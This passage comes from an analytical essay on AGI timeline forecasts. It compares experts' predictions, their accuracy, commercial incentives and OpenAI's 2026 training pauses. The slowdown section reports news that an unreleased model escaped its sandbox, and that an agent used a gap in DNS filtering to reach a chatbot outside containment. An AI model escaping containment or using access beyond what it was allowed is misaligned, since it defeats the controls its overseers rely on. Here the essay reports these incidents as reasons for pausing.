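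| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for both tests were more optimistic than most of the panel's, but progress was still much faster than he predicted. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. To correct for the leaders' optimism, Todd suggests assuming that whatever they say will happen in six months will take between six and 18.

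He attributes his errors partly to not knowing, in early 2025, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He therefore often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. On many tests, going from 2 to 4 per cent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20, so a model with a very low score may be close to a rapid rise.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to show the opposite. By mid-August it had graded five prominent forecasts and found four wrong, all because AI had done less than predicted. The wrong forecasts included Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The one correct forecast was that AI would achieve a gold-medal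 score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

The two results are fairly easy to reconcile. The Ledger picks the most prominent predictions, which tend to be the boldest, and counts one that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd's correction allows for the delay. By 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic adopts, so Amodei's forecast was wrong about the date but not far wrong about the direction, at least for his own company.

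If Todd's rule holds for longer forecasts, the stated time should be multiplied by one to three. Amodei's one to two years becomes one to six, or 2027 to the start of 2032. OpenAI's automated researcher, due 18 months after the company restated the goal, would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031. Extending the rule this far is speculative, because it comes from predictions about the next few months, and errors may grow faster over several years. Even so, the leaders' record is compatible with AGI in the early 2030s as well as in 2027.

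Most of the questions in Todd's scoring concern mathematics, programming and revenue. The forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. None of the results he gives tests whether AI can predict the physical world, so someone who expects AGI to wait for robots could still be right. One big surprise during the 18 months, the persistence of the faster trend, affected many of the forecasts at once, so the record is weaker evidence than a dozen independent misses would be.

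### Four causes of disagreement

Forecasters disagree about what AGI is, whether AI will run the whole cycle of AI research without people, whether AGI needs physical skill, and how much the need for computing power and experiments will slow progress.

| | Standard | Will the loop close without people? | Does physical skill count? | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Better than humans at everything | Probably, within a few years | Not as a separate condition | Chips and training time |
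| Hassabis | The full human range, including new theories | "An unknown" | Yes | Experiments, robots and computing power |
| Legg | What people can typically do | Mainly a matter for after AGI | No | Training runs, experiments, hardware and energy |
| Khoja | A well-educated adult, on ten abilities | Not necessary | No | Continual learning |
| LeCun | Human level, including what children learn by watching | Sceptical | Yes | Finding a new kind of design |
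| OpenAI's researcher goal | AI research only | No, people supervise it | No | Research work that agents don't yet speed up |

Hinton's and Bengio's ranges are too broad to place on anything except the standard, which for both is superhuman AI.

The definition of AGI can change which of two forecasters has the earlier date. Legg's headline date is earlier than Hassabis's, but he has also said that full AGI would follow minimal AGI by three to six years. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would arrive between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Hassabis expects something like full AGI in 2028 or 2029, so unless Legg has since shortened the interval, his date for full AGI is later than Hassabis's.

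LeCun's standard for AGI is hard to separate from the need for physical skill, because he thinks perception and movement are a large part of intelligence. More computing power would not bring his date forward much, since he believes companies are using it on the wrong design. Faster research could bring it forward if AI systems doing the research found the right design, but he doubts that today's models can.

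### What separates Amodei from Hassabis?

Amodei and Hassabis answered the same questions on the same stage, so they are the best pair for measuring what causes experts' dates to differ. In January 2026, the middle of Amodei's range was July 2027 and the middle of Hassabis's was July 2033, six years later.

Different definitions of AGI don't explain the gap between the dates. If they did, Amodei's date should be the later one, because "better than humans at everything" is at least as demanding as the full range of human cognitive abilities.

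Amodei said on stage that he thought the difference "ultimately comes down to how fast you close the loop on coding". Hassabis's change of mind provides a rough test of that. By October the middle of his range was April 2029, which removes four and a quarter years of the original gap, or about 70 per cent. His definition had not changed, so most of the January gap seems to have come from how fast the two men expected progress to be, not from different definitions.

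The remaining 30 per cent, about a year and nine months, roughly covers physical skill and limits on computing power and experiments. Both men accept that chips are a limit, so chips probably account for little of the difference. Hassabis gives more weight to robots and to laboratory work in the natural sciences.

| Cause | Share of the six-year gap |
|---|---|
| Definition of AGI | None |
| Speed of progress, including whether the loop closes | About 70% |
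| Physical skill, experiments and computing power | About 30% |

The split is only as reliable as the forecasts, which Hassabis and Amodei both gave in passing. Using Hassabis's other January figure, a 50 per cent chance by the end of 2030, the gap was about three and a half years and his revision removed about half of it. He may also have become more hopeful about robots, which the calculation would wrongly count under speed. The calculation also assumes that Amodei still holds his January view. Even so, the definition of AGI seems to explain little of their disagreement however the calculation is done, although it explains a great deal elsewhere.

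### Commercial interests

Company leaders gain from predicting early dates for AGI, because investors will pay more for shares in a company they believe will soon have AI that can do almost any job. Amodei said at Davos that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year, to about $10 billion in 2025, and that more capable models earn more. Anthropic was raising money at the time and has since filed to go public. Investors are also funding work on self-improvement. Axios reports that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with several colleagues to start Discovery Loop, which plans to use its automated research system to improve its own AI first.

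LeCun has an interest too, but his favors later dates. His company, AMI Labs, raised its money on the idea that language models will not be enough to reach AGI. If Amodei is right about 2027, much of the reason for that investment disappears. Academics and forecasters have reputations to protect, and a bold position in either direction attracts readers.

If someone would profit from a forecast, that is a reason to check it, but it doesn't show how wrong the forecast is. On Todd's evidence, the leaders' bias was small, and superforecasters, who had much less at stake, made larger errors in the opposite direction. Leaders have a motive to skew their forecasts, but they also have information from seeing unreleased models. Outsiders can correct for a consistent bias if they have a record of past forecasts to measure it.

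Another forecast comes due by January 2027. Amodei said at Davos that models might do most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish within six to 12 months. In July, OpenAI's agents still needed human help with many half-day tasks, which suggests that models won't do all of an engineer's work by January.

Amodei and Hassabis both said they would prefer AGI to come later, which is also slight evidence against the charge of pure salesmanship. Talk of danger can help sell a powerful product, but it also invites regulation.

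### Deliberate slowdown

Most AGI forecasts predict what will become possible and leave out the chance that people will choose to wait, which stopped being hypothetical in 2026.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing down. It paused some reinforcement learning, and the pause was to last two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the decision to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and that the company had moved resources towards safety.

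OpenAI's second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that an agent that was supposed to be looking up information used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, to reach a public chatbot outside the sandbox. Monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training its newest models, evaluating them and running them with tools, but kept ChatGPT and its other public services running. It also abandoned the training run involved and said more pauses were possible.

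Together the two pauses lasted about 25 days, around 1 per cent of the six-year gap between Amodei's and Hassabis's dates. The true delay could be longer, since OpenAI has to repeat the abandoned run, or shorter, since chips that can't train one model can be used for other work. PyTorchKR's *OpenAI, 자동화 연구 인턴 목표 달성 발표와 함께 공개한 사내 측정치* (2026) notes that OpenAI's September report charts how the company reallocated its GPUs, the chips used for training, under the safety restrictions. If GPUs move to models that the restrictions don't cover, research on those models may speed up. If they move to safety work, new capabilities are delayed more, but a later model may be ready for release sooner.

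A pause at one company may not delay AGI at all. Even if the nearest rival is a month behind, a two-month pause delays AGI by only a month, because the rival gets there first. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (1 December 2026) reports that OpenAI described its pause as a competitive disadvantage.

The company now wants developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit. It has not yet said where the first limit should be.

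Leaders have moved towards the idea of a slowdown during the year. At Davos, Amodei said he would like to slow down to Hassabis's timeline but couldn't, because geopolitical rivals were building the same technology and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. By September he was publicly calling for a slower pace, with Altman's support, according to 北京商报. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for the whole industry to slow down. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman raised the possibility of a voluntary pause with rival laboratories at a staff meeting the same month. In October he took employees through three proposals that the industry had discussed, but The Information predicted in *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0'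 Problem* that the company would find out how difficult it is to get every leading developer to agree.

An agreement to slow down could delay AGI far more than the pauses so far, if the laboratories kept to it. If AGI is two years away at today's pace, halving that pace would make it four years away. That delay would move Hassabis's October forecast most of the way back to the earliest date in the range he gave in January, even if his view of the technology stayed the same.
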